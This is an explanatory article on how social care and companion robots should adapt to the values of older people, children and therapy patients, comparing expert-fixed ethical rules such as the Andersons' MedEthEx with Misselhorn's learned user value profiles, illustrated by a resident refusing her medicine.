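# How social robots should adapt to the values of older people, children and therapy patients

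## Care, companion and therapy robots, and what it means for one to adapt to a user's values

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture or touch. Care homes, hospitals, therapists and families use them with people who are old, ill or very young. Roboticists call a social robot socially assistive when it helps mainly by reminding, coaching, comforting or otherwise interacting with people, rather than by doing physical work. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes socially assistive robots from robotic arms and smart wheelchairs, from telepresence robots that clinicians steer remotely, and from robots that deliver supplies or disinfect rooms. These categories overlap in practice.

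Many social robots now adjust to individual users by storing their names, picking topics they enjoy and changing the timing of reminders. A robot that can learn that its user hates fuss could also learn to stop mentioning her pills. Engineers, philosophers, clinicians and families disagree about whether it should, and about how far robots should adapt in general.

### The robots and who uses them

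PARO is a robotic baby seal from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, 57 centimetres long and about two and a half kilograms. It doesn't speak, but when someone strokes it or talks to it, it moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and makes sounds. According to Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, it learns the name its users give it, and its gestures and sounds grow more affectionate with use. Its best-known users are people with dementia, and the 85 group-home residents in that trial were about 87 years old on average. Younger people also use it. Shibata, its inventor, counted 22 PAROs in daily use with Ukrainian refugees in Poland in July 2025, some of them in UNICEF centres for children and their families. According to Tokyo Metropolitan University's press release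 *世界初、科学的なエビデンス* (2026), PARO is used in therapeutic settings in about 50 countries. The United States and several other countries class it as a medical device, and Japanese care providers can claim up to three quarters of its price from public funds, up to a limit of 300,000 yen.

NAO and Pepper are humanoids from the French company Aldebaran. NAO is small and walks on two legs; Pepper is 1.21 metres tall and rolls on wheels. Aldebaran said it had sold about 20,000 NAOs and 17,000 Peppers in 70 countries, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025). These are lifetime sales to all kinds of customers, so it is hard to tell from them how many robots still run or work in care. Most NAOs went to universities and research institutes, which wrote their own applications for children and older people, as Robophilosophy's *Pepper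 and NAO in Chinese Hands* recounts. NAO's uses have included coaching children with diabetes, running physiotherapy sessions, and assisting adults in therapy with autistic children, according to Science Museum Group's *Nao V5 Evolution humanoid robot*. In Japan, SoftBank Robotics' *介護向け人型ロボット「Pepper for Care」* reports that more than 150 facilities use a rented version of Pepper that leads exercises, quizzes and songs. Aldebaran went into receivership in 2025, and the Chinese firm Maxvision bought both designs. Maxvision's French subsidiary, Maxtronics, now develops and supports NAO.

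ElliQ is a tabletop robot that looks like a small lamp, with an eyeless head that lights up and swivels. It talks, gives medication reminders, and starts conversations on its own. Most of its users are older adults living at home. UTMB Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) reports that it is in "thousands of homes" across the United States. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to reimburse it through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply it to selected groups, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*.

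Companion robots for children are closer to toys. In 2020 the Californian company Embodied began selling Moxie, a tabletop robot with an animated face, for children of about five to ten. Moxie led them through stories, breathing exercises and talk about feelings, until the company announced in late 2024 that it was closing. Public sales figures for robots of this kind are scarce.

Much simpler machines outnumber all of these. Ageless Innovation (2026), which makes battery-powered cats and dogs for older people, says that it passed 750,000 "adoptions" in 2025. Researchers have studied a different mix of robots. Of the 33 studies in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes*, a 2024 review, eleven mentioned PARO, five NAO and four Pepper. A good deal of what researchers know about robots in care homes therefore comes from PARO, a robotic seal that cannot speak,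 although the newer products entering private homes talk to people throughout the day.

### What makes a user vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person who, because of age, illness, disability or dependence on care, is less able to judge or resist what a robot does. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point to poor hearing and sight, cognitive decline and little experience with digital devices as causes. A person's surroundings also matter, because someone with few visitors has less reason to send a robot away. Residents with dementia often live with loneliness and distress while short-staffed carers put physical tasks first, according to *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, a 2026 study.

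Vulnerability also varies with the decision at hand. In care law and medicine, decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person may have the capacity to choose lunch but not to consent to surgery. When an adult lacks capacity or the user is a child, a relative, guardian or professional decides as a proxy. In Inoue and colleagues' trial, relatives or guardians signed the consent forms, the researchers confirmed consent with the residents themselves whenever possible, and staff checked each day that a resident was willing to take part. A resident could therefore decline to use the robot seal that day even if a relative had consented to the trial.

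### Why the body matters

A robot can nag, flatter or record people, as a phone's voice assistant can, but a robot in the room is harder to ignore than an app that can be silenced with one tap. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a wheeled research robot in New Hampshire that rolls into a couple's living room several times a day. It asks the husband, who has a brain injury and dementia, whether he wants to exercise, and prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

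PARO is designed to be held and stroked, but people are warier of robots that touch them. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 Kyung Hee University survey of 104 older Koreans, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies and 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them. A humanoid that trips can also injure a frail person.

A robot carries its sensors wherever it goes, including into private rooms. In the same Korean survey, the function in greatest demand was a safety check during bathing and bathroom use, which 32.7% wanted. This check requires sensing in the room where people most expect to be alone. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may ask for detailed data, while residents prefer strong limits on recording and sharing.

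A physical body does not guarantee better engagement. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes an experiment by Lima and colleagues that compared a smart speaker, an animated face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care. Verbal engagement was above 94% in all three conditions. The robot was the most mentally demanding, because people had to remember the name that activated it.

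### From scripts to language models

Until a few years ago, designers wrote nearly every sentence spoken by robots such as NAO or Pepper, along with rules for choosing among them, such as asking where it hurts if the user mentions pain. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, composes a new reply each time. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, the model writes a response, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Qiu and colleagues found that research teams usually add the model to an existing robot as a conversation module and leave the movement software largely unchanged, so the robot can talk freely but its movements remain limited. In a few experiments, the model also interprets spoken requests and passes them to a fixed set of physical functions, for example in assisted feeding.

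Commercial products have also adopted generative AI. Intuition Robotics recently added large language models to ElliQ, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*. Pepper for Care uses generative AI to converse, and Robophilosophy's *NAO Robotics SA* mentions a NAO edition with ChatGPT. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes were testing conversational robots with Alzheimer's patients in September 2026.

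Qiu and colleagues cite a deployment in a geriatric day-care unit where Blavette and colleagues improved a robot over several rounds and gave it a language model. Its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, and its acceptability score from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30. Because the robot changed in other ways too, the language model may not account for all of the improvement.

An ethics committee could read a robot's whole script before any resident heard it, but nobody can review a language model's sentences in advance. This matters for values because the model balances comfort against warning in those sentences. It can respond to what a particular person cares about in more detail than any scriptwriter could, but it can also misjudge that person in ways nobody approved.

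### Values, preferences and needs

A value is something a person considers important in life, such as independence, privacy or health. It is more stable and general than a preference, which is a liking for one thing over another at a given moment. A need is something a person requires to avoid harm, whether or not they want it.

An 85-year-old woman who walks to the bathroom at night may prefer that her robot keep quiet and leave the hall light low. These preferences can change, and next week she may want the light brighter. She also wants no person or camera near the bathroom door because she values privacy, which she has guarded all her life and which affects other choices, such as which letters she lets her son open. She needs to reach the bathroom without falling, even if she laughs at the risk. Designers can easily make the robot keep quiet, but if it stays away from the door, she may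 fall and lie on the floor until morning, and following her with a camera would violate a value she has held for decades.

A value profile records which values a user holds and how important each is relative to the others. Value adaptation means changing a robot's choices to fit its user's profile. The profile might come from an interview, from relatives or from the user's behaviour, though behaviour is ambiguous evidence. For example, a woman who no longer tells the robot to leave the room may have come to trust it or may have given up asking.

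### Manner, weighing and goals

Value adaptation is easy to confuse with ordinary personalisation because a robot can adapt at three levels: its manner, how it weighs values, and its goals.

Manner covers voice, pace, timing and distance. Most of what companies and researchers call personalisation is a change of manner. The ElliQ brochure for Washington's Medicaid recipients advertises routines that suit the user's "preferences and pace". Pinto and colleagues, whose work Qiu and colleagues review, describe robots that remember earlier conversations and adopt culturally fitting voices. A mistake of manner usually does little harm if somebody can undo it, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ask for controls that let people review, pause or reset such changes. PARO's increasingly affectionate behaviour is also a change of manner, but it is a harder case because it may deepen a user's attachment,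 an emotional bond with the robot whose loss would cause distress, and resetting the robot would not reverse that.

Weighing is how the robot balances values that conflict. A robot that adapts its weighing would keep its distance from the woman in the hallway, because her profile ranks privacy above safety, but would follow a neighbour who is terrified of falling. Unlike a change of voice, this kind of adaptation needs to be justified, because the profile may be wrong, a broken hip may never heal, and the staff responsible for her safety have a stake in the choice. One response is to add safeguards, meaning limits or procedures that stay in force whatever the robot learns about the user, such as a rule that it always calls for help after a fall.

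A robot's goals are the outcomes it tries to bring about. The machine in the hallway might aim to prevent falls, to keep the woman in her own home for as long as possible, or to document her decline for a doctor. She could live with it for months without noticing which. Several parties can influence ElliQ's goals. Relatives and other caregivers can set care goals through an app, according to Intuition Robotics. Fierce Healthcare describes software that estimates how well the user manages daily tasks, helps complete short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, alerts clinicians to changes, and helps health plans with their quality measures. All of this may benefit the user, but a person who believes she is chatting with a companion may also be undergoing an assessment, and she, her daughter and her insurer may want different things from the conversation. Whoever changes a robot's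 goals should therefore give the user a reason, and someone identifiable must be accountable for the change.

### The resident who refuses her medicine

A care home resident is prescribed a medicine to take every evening. A robot reminds her, and she refuses to take it. The robot can accept the refusal and drop the subject. It can try to persuade her by explaining what the medicine is for, asking what bothers her about it, or raising it again in an hour. Or it can report the refusal to a nurse, even if she asks it not to.

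Accepting her refusal respects her independence but may damage her health. Persuasion may help her reach a decision she would stand by later, or it may wear her down, especially if the robot has spent months learning which tone works on her. Reporting the refusal protects her health but reduces her privacy, and she may confide less in the robot afterwards. The best choice depends largely on whether the tablet is a vitamin or a heart drug, whether it makes her sick, and whether she has the capacity to make this decision. Machine ethicists have tried to assign numerical values to the options.

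In this case, the resident and the robot can also each override, or set aside, the other's decision. The resident does so when she orders the robot to stop reminding her, and the robot does so when it reports her despite her objection.

Writers on these robots disagree about who should settle such a case. Some think experts should fix the robot's principles in advance, so that every resident has the same protection. Others think the robot should learn the user's own values and follow them, even where a clinician would choose differently. A third group wants users, relatives and care staff to settle the values together and revisit them as circumstances change. A fourth view concerns emotional deception, where a robot's appearance or behaviour leads a user to believe that it has feelings or cares about her. Its supporters think designers should limit simulated feelings whatever the user prefers,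 even if a show of affection would persuade her to take the tablet.

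## The view that experts should fix the robot's principles

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have argued since the early 2000s that a robot should follow explicit principles drawn from cases on which ethicists agree. If a care home adopted this view, ethicists would decide beforehand how to weigh a resident's independence against her health. The resident who refuses her evening tablet would not have to negotiate this with her robot, which would respond to the same kind of refusal in the same way for every resident.

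### The case for explicit principles

Even a simple home robot raises ethical questions. Anderson and Anderson point out in *Machine Ethics* that a robot that watches its user affects her privacy, and that its offer to remind her of a favourite programme is a promise it may have to break.

A family, a care home or a regulator can read an explicit principle before a robot acts on it and check afterwards whether the robot followed it. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, add that the principle helps justify the robot's conduct. Engineers can trace an action to the clause that selected it, and the clause to the judged cases it was based on. A daughter who asks why the robot told a nurse about her mother's refusal could therefore get a specific answer and dispute it.

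In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson doubts that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of deep-learning systems, which learn from unvetted data. Susan Anderson objects to building all human values into machines, because people often behave badly. For the same reason, the couple would rather ask ethicists what a carer should do than train a robot on what carers actually do.

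The proposal works only if ethicists agree often enough to supply the cases. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect they will, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This is plausible for some care tasks, since hardly anyone would defend a robot that went on fetching books while a resident in distress asked for a nurse. The Andersons think a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

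### From adding up pleasure to weighing duties

The Andersons began with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, because it resembles arithmetic. They and the computer scientist Chris Armen wrote a program called Jeremy, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person affected, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, a singalong that would very probably please one resident a little (1 × 0.8) and has a small chance of making her neighbour miserable (−2 × 0.2) scores 0.4.

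They abandoned this approach because such a sum can justify violating one person's rights to benefit others, for example by killing one person to save five.

Christopher Cloos avoided part of that problem in his 2005 design for the Utilibot, a home robot that would consider only its user's wellbeing. As Misselhorn (2024) describes the plan in *Machine Ethics in Care*, the user would fill in a long questionnaire about her health, habits and family history. A wearable device would then track vital signs such as her pulse and blood pressure, and sensors around the house would record what was happening when they changed. From these data the robot would estimate how each possible action would affect her health and choose the most beneficial one. For example, it might detect the signs of a heart attack early, ask about chest pain and call an ambulance. Misselhorn objects that the robot would collect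 and pass on highly sensitive data without considering the user's privacy. It would also consider a refusal only for its effect on the user's wellbeing.

The Andersons turned instead to W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless another duty outweighs it in the situation. For example, a person may break a promise to prevent a serious injury. Ross left such conflicts to intuition, but the Andersons wanted a procedure for settling them because they thought relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do.

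### Learning a rule from judged cases

Anderson and colleagues tried their method in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a competent adult patient has refused a treatment. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties from biomedical ethics: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence).

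Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For avoiding harm, an action scores +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm and −2 if it will probably allow it. The score for doing good depends on how much the action would improve or worsen the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, accepting a refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if she does not, while trying again always scores −1. A fully autonomous refusal is based on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

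The project's ethicist gave verdicts on four cases, drawing on work by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The table shows the score for accepting minus the score for trying again, so a negative number means that trying again scored higher.

| The refusal | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +3 | −4 | −4 | Accept |
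| A patient with a virus refuses medicine for the symptoms because of false rumours about its safety | +2 | 0 | −2 | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer, convinced that he is free of it, refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +2 | −2 | −2 | Try again |
| A depressed patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face | +2 | 0 | −4 | Try again |

The program learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that is true of every correct example and false of every incorrect one. Swapping the two actions in each judged case produced the incorrect examples. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how a later version of the software runs this search. The program starts with a rule so loose that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum score differences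 in the rule until the rule accepts no incorrect examples. If the rule no longer covers a correct example, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it, and continues until the rule fits all the examples. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find another feature that distinguishes them or widen the scoring scale.

The rule that MedEthEx learned prefers one action to another if any of these conditions holds:

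- it scores at least 3 higher on autonomy;
- it scores at least 1 higher on avoiding harm and at most 2 lower on autonomy;
- it scores at least 3 higher on doing good and at most 2 lower on autonomy;
- it scores at most 1 lower on autonomy, 1 lower on avoiding harm and 3 lower on doing good.

Under the Andersons' rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forfeit a great benefit. Misselhorn summarizes the rule as having caregivers "override" the patient's decision, but the Andersons use the word "challenge". Trying to change a patient's mind still leaves the decision with the patient.

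A weighted sum of the duties cannot reproduce the four verdicts. If *a*, *h* and *g* are the weights of autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*, so autonomy must weigh more than the other two duties together. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the Andersons needed a rule with separate clauses.

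There are 18 possible cases, because harm and lost benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal either is or is not fully autonomous. The rule learned from four cases also settled the other fourteen, but twelve of those follow from the ethicist's verdicts without any machine learning. If a fully autonomous refusal stands even when the patient will probably die, it also stands in the eight cases where less is at stake, and similar reasoning settles four more. The program had to extrapolate only in the two cases where accepting a less than fully autonomous refusal would allow harm but forfeit no benefit. Its main contribution was to turn the verdicts into a short rule that people can read and criticise.

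### The medicine case under two rules

Suppose the care home resident's tablet is an antibiotic to prevent complications that are not too serious. She refuses it for religious reasons and understands the consequences. Misselhorn scores such a case as follows.

| Duty | Accept | Persuade | Persuade minus accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Avoiding harm | −1 | +1 | +2 |
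| Doing good | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Under the 2006 rule, the robot should accept her refusal. Persuading her does better on the other two duties, but it scores 3 points lower on autonomy, and the rule allows a loss of at most 2.

The Andersons later published another rule, which Misselhorn applies to the question of whether a machine should notify staff about a missed medicine. It prefers an action if at least one of these conditions holds:

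- the harm difference is at least 1;
- the benefit difference is at least 3;
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.

In the first condition, a positive "harm difference" means less harm, although read literally the condition favours the more harmful action. *GenEth* explains that Anderson and Anderson score an action by how well it satisfies the duty to minimise harm.

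With the same scores, the robot would try to persuade her under the later rule. Persuading scores 2 higher on avoiding harm, and the first condition requires a difference of only 1, so her autonomy does not affect the result. Accepting her refusal meets none of the three conditions. The robot would also tell the nurse, because Misselhorn explains that under this rule the machine informs staff whenever a missed medicine causes any harm.

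The two rules answer different questions, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But under one, the robot would leave the resident alone because she understands her choice, while under the other it could try to persuade her or report her over a moderate harm. Anyone who wants experts to fix the robot's principles also has to say which question the experts should answer.

The later rule does protect refusals when little is at stake. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss a medicine that would only make a patient more comfortable. They score notifying staff at 0 for harm, +1 for good and −2 for autonomy, and not notifying them at 0, −1 and +2. Notifying staff gains only 2 of the 3 points of benefit the rule requires and loses 4 points of autonomy, so the robot does not notify them.

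### Robots that rank their actions

The Andersons first put such a principle into a physical robot, a NAO that reminded patients to take their medicine. According to Anderson and Anderson, an overseer told the robot when the medicine was due, how much harm missing it could do (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the greatest benefit expected from the medicine and how many hours it would take for the patient to lose that benefit. As time passed, the robot adjusted its scores for reminding the patient again, accepting the refusal and contacting the overseer. Misselhorn sees an advantage over a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals, because this robot's timing depends on what the patient stands to lose. In Scientific American in 2010, the Andersons acknowledged that the robot could choose among only a few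 options.

A later version, which Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, gives a NAO robot a wider choice of six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging with her, warning her, notifying staff and looking for a task. What the robot perceives, such as a low battery or a refused medicine, determines how each action scores on seven duties. The robot ranks the actions by its principle and carries out the top one. In one worked example it chooses to remind the patient, the only action that honours a commitment, although charging would do more for the robot's readiness and looking for a task would do more good.

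Anderson and Anderson illustrate this continuous sorting with an imagined day in the life of EthEl, an "ethical eldercare robot" in an assisted living facility. EthEl reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable, but he is talking with someone and says he will take it later. The robot accepts, because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit, and goes back to visiting other residents. Later, preventing harm outweighs his autonomy, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. EthEl reminds him again, explains why it cannot accept another delay, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse. The Andersons value this design because the principle can lead the robot to help someone, whereas a list of forbidden acts can only prevent it from doing things.

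The ranking determines which action the robot takes, but not how it carries the action out. In the 2006 scheme, trying again scores −1 on autonomy whether the health worker asks one gentle question or pleads for an hour. A robot that uses a language model to word its reminders could therefore follow the principle exactly and still pressure the resident with wording that ethicists would reject.

### Several theories, or several orders of priority

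Ethicists also disagree about moral theory. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues therefore give a robot a separate set of cases for each of five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. A sixth set represents the opinions of ordinary adults. The cases come from surveys of 22 ethics experts and 100 members of the public.

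In their example, a NAO robot watches an older adult practise sorting pills and has to choose between an honest assessment and false encouragement. It registers whether her performance is acceptable or poor and whether she is calm or frustrated. It then finds the closest case under the theory selected in advance and picks an action at random, with probabilities taken from the survey answers. Two people who make the same mistake in the same mood may therefore get different feedback, one honest and the other falsely encouraging. The design allows for disagreement among experts, but it loses much of the predictability that makes the Andersons' approach attractive, and someone still has to select the theory. Chen and colleagues plan to test the robot with people but report no results yet.

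In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues put more emphasis on making designers' choices visible. Designers identify the values a robot should uphold, then the social norms that express those values, then the goals that follow from the norms. They record the links in a tree, so that anyone who later questions the robot's behaviour can see what the designers decided and why. Dignum and colleagues also want robots to be able to explain their decisions, and they hold people and companies responsible for what robots do.

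In one example of the method, a robot called Robin helps an elderly man called Abe, whose son Bob is his main caregiver. A "friendly" Robin ranks freedom of choice above health and health above security. A "healthy" Robin puts health first, and a "servant" Robin, which obeys the caregiver, puts security first. Both put freedom of choice last. If Abe wants a pizza that his diet plan forbids, Robin follows whichever value ranks higher. The lower values still count when nothing conflicts with them, so even the healthy Robin turns on the television when Abe asks. This is a looser version of the expert view, because designers fix the list of values but the order can differ between households. It leaves open whether Abe or Bob should choose the order.

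### Whether ethicists can decide for the user

Misselhorn doubts that ethicists have the authority to make binding decisions for other people. She draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that careful, rational people can disagree about moral questions because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and people's experiences shape how they weigh values. She infers that people have a right to make their own moral decisions. This right matters especially in care, where the consequences often fall mainly on the person receiving it. If experts alone decided how a robot should treat that person, they would be acting paternalistically by putting their judgement of the person's good in place of the person's own. The Andersons have more recently worked on combining expert principles with crowd-sourced public opinion. Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's view to the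 experts'.

In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons defend ethical expertise, arguing that people can become better at moral judgement through years of careful reflection and that someone without this practice is unlikely to judge a dilemma best. Hooker and Kim agree that robots need explicit principles but do not want to base them on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and they argue that professionals do no better than anyone else. They admit that their evidence on professionals is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists live by their own beliefs. Hooker and Kim would derive a robot's rules from tests of consistency, such as whether the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. Philosophers would still have to choose the tests, so this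 proposal addresses unreliable intuitions better than it addresses the lack of authority.

Hooker and Kim also object to giving autonomy a number. If violating one person's autonomy would benefit ten thousand others, they argue, the violation would need a score of −10,001 to be ruled out. This is a good objection to a robot that adds up scores, but the Andersons' rules compare each duty with a threshold, and the 2006 rule lets a fully autonomous refusal stand whatever the patient loses. The later rule is more vulnerable to the objection, because a single point of harm can decide the case before autonomy is counted.

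The Andersons' main answer to disagreement is to keep machines out of contested decisions. To test how much ethicists agree, they gave five of them 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists chose the same answer as the system in 123 of 140 responses (88%), and no majority opposed it on any question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without those answers, the figure is 95 of 112 (85%). About 60% of the questions were cases the system had trained on, so the test shows more about whether other ethicists share the project's judgements than about how well the rules handle new cases.

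Treatment refusals caused the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson respond that people are less likely to expect a machine to work in such a sensitive area. But the resident refusing her tablet is such a case, and the robot is already in the room. Hooker and Kim point out that not choosing is also a choice. For programs that only give advice, the Andersons suggested passing difficult decisions to a human. But if a care robot passes this decision to a nurse, it reports the resident's refusal, which is one of the disputed options. If it leaves the decision to the resident, it accepts her refusal.

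Misselhorn also objects that the three duties do not distinguish physical health from psychological wellbeing and may not capture dignity, privacy or play, and that the robots handle little beyond medication. Meier, Hein and colleagues have since built a program, described in *METHAD*, that covers a range of dilemmas in medical institutions, but it advises people and does not control a robot. The Andersons can partly answer these objections. As they explain in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, their approach allows different duties for different fields, and designers can add or remove duties as the need becomes clear. With a duty to protect privacy, for instance, the robot could consider how reporting to the nurse would affect the resident.

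Experts would still decide how much that matters, once for everybody. The Andersons' rules take some account of individuals, because the scores depend on what the medicine does and how well the person understands her choice, but the thresholds are the same for everyone. Two neighbours who refuse the same tablet with the same understanding get the same response, even if one would be grateful for a nurse's visit and the other would feel betrayed. One advantage of uniform thresholds is that a resident cannot lose her protection because a robot misread her silence as consent. This is a good reason to fix the response to a fall or a dangerous overdose, but a much weaker one when a competent woman refuses a tablet and the consequences are mainly hers. For such cases, Misselhorn proposes that the robot learn how each user weighs the values involved.

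## The view that the robot should follow the user's own values

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, proposes that a care robot act as a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of its user's moral character. If a woman refused to take a tablet, the robot would respond according to how she ranks independence, health and privacy. Misselhorn's proposal is meant for people who live at home, where one robot can serve one person.

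### A fixed list of values and learned weights

In this design, people choose the values in advance, and the robot learns only how much weight its user gives to each. Misselhorn rejects a robot that would learn its whole morality from examples, because nobody could tell when it had learned enough, predict its behaviour or see how it had reached a decision.

The list comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. The approach measures how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how pleased or rich they are. People need certain capabilities to flourish, and have a moral claim to them. These include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of their mind and senses, and the freedom to form their own idea of a good life. With such a list, a robot can consider several distinct values,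 which the Utilibot's single measure of wellbeing did not allow.

In the process Misselhorn (2019) describes in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, researchers first interview older people about what matters to them in care and use the capabilities to sort the answers. They then write scenarios from daily care in which values conflict, and programmers translate these into a form the robot can process. Once in the home, the robot presents the scenarios to its user, most simply as text on a screen, and asks her to choose. In one scenario, she decides how often and how obtrusively the robot should step in when she is not moving, which sets autonomy against health. In another, she decides whether it should record her medical condition constantly and report it to a hospital, which sets privacy against health. The robot works out her value profile from her choices and applies it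 to new situations.

The robot keeps learning after this training phase. The user can tell it whether its decisions were right, and it adjusts the profile. She can also override any decision at any time. The robot monitors itself, regularly reports whether it is working correctly, and switches itself off if a fault makes it unsafe. But a frail person who lives alone may depend on the robot to notice a fall, so somebody else would need to know that it has stopped.

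### The argument from autonomy

Misselhorn considers people who want to stay in their own homes but are too frail to manage alone. A robot can help them only if it works without constant supervision, and it will then face situations that call for a moral decision. Using values supplied by experts or relatives would expose the user to the paternalism that Misselhorn criticises in the Andersons' approach. A robot that follows the user's own values supports the user's personal autonomy, which Misselhorn understands as the capacity to run one's life by the values one cherishes most. She thinks a moral avatar might protect autonomy even better than human carers and relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views.

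A follower of Immanuel Kant could object that making moral decisions is the core of autonomy, so people give some of it up when they hand decisions to a machine. Misselhorn answers that the avatar decides only where the user cannot, and that working through the scenarios exercises the user's moral judgement. She also considers whether a robot steered by remote control would leave the user more autonomy, but replies that it could not remind the user of a medicine she is about to forget. This is convincing for reminders but less so for the refused tablet. The resident has already decided, so a robot that consults her profile before telling the nurse is not making a decision she was unable to make, and it could ask her instead.

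Misselhorn also answers the more basic objection that autonomy is the wrong guiding value because every care relationship involves dependence and vulnerability. She cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh for this objection, but replies that it is patronising to dismiss older people who want to decide for themselves. She accepts that nobody should have to use such a robot, and that it must not leave its user socially isolated.

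The proposal covers only people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired and who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. This excludes many people with dementia, PARO's best-known users. Deciding who qualifies is also hard in practice, since the robot is meant to help people who forget their medicine.

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, by Sorell and Draper, also puts autonomy first in its framework for frail older people with decision-making capacity, especially those living alone. Its six values are autonomy, independence, enablement (support for doing things oneself), safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy means choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, while independence means being able to do so without other people's help or consent. A woman who decides what to wear but needs a carer to dress her has autonomy without much independence,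 and a robot could give her more independence.

Sorell and Draper put autonomy above safety. For healthy older users, they suggest that if a sensor detects a missed tablet, it should alert the user, not a distant carer, and let her decide whether to take it. But they say a lifting robot should refuse a user's request to be dropped from a balcony, because it could not normally tell whether she had made the request competently and freely.

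Sorell and Draper's ranking, which focus groups later discussed, is the same for everyone. A user who wants close monitoring can still have it, because choosing it exercises her autonomy. Sorell and Draper reject the capability approach as a basis for elder care, arguing that its idea of flourishing, which Nussbaum takes from Aristotle, favours the stages of life before people's abilities decline. Misselhorn's learned weights partly meet this criticism. She expects people to weigh capabilities differently as they age, and she thinks younger people are bad at predicting how.

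### An illustration: two profiles and one refused tablet

The users, scores and formula in this illustration are invented. Edith and Rosa are both frail and mentally competent. Each has a robot that tracks three values, autonomy (*A*), health (*H*) and privacy (*P*), and gives each value 10 points at the start. Whenever an answer puts value *i* ahead of value *j*, the robot moves two points between them:

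*w<sub>i</sub>* ← *w<sub>i</sub>* + 2 and *w<sub>j</sub>* ← *w<sub>j</sub>* − 2

The robot asks three questions:

- If you sit still for an hour, should I come and check on you? (health or autonomy)
- Should I send your blood pressure to the clinic every day? (health or privacy)
- Should I comment when you eat something your diet plan forbids? (health or autonomy)

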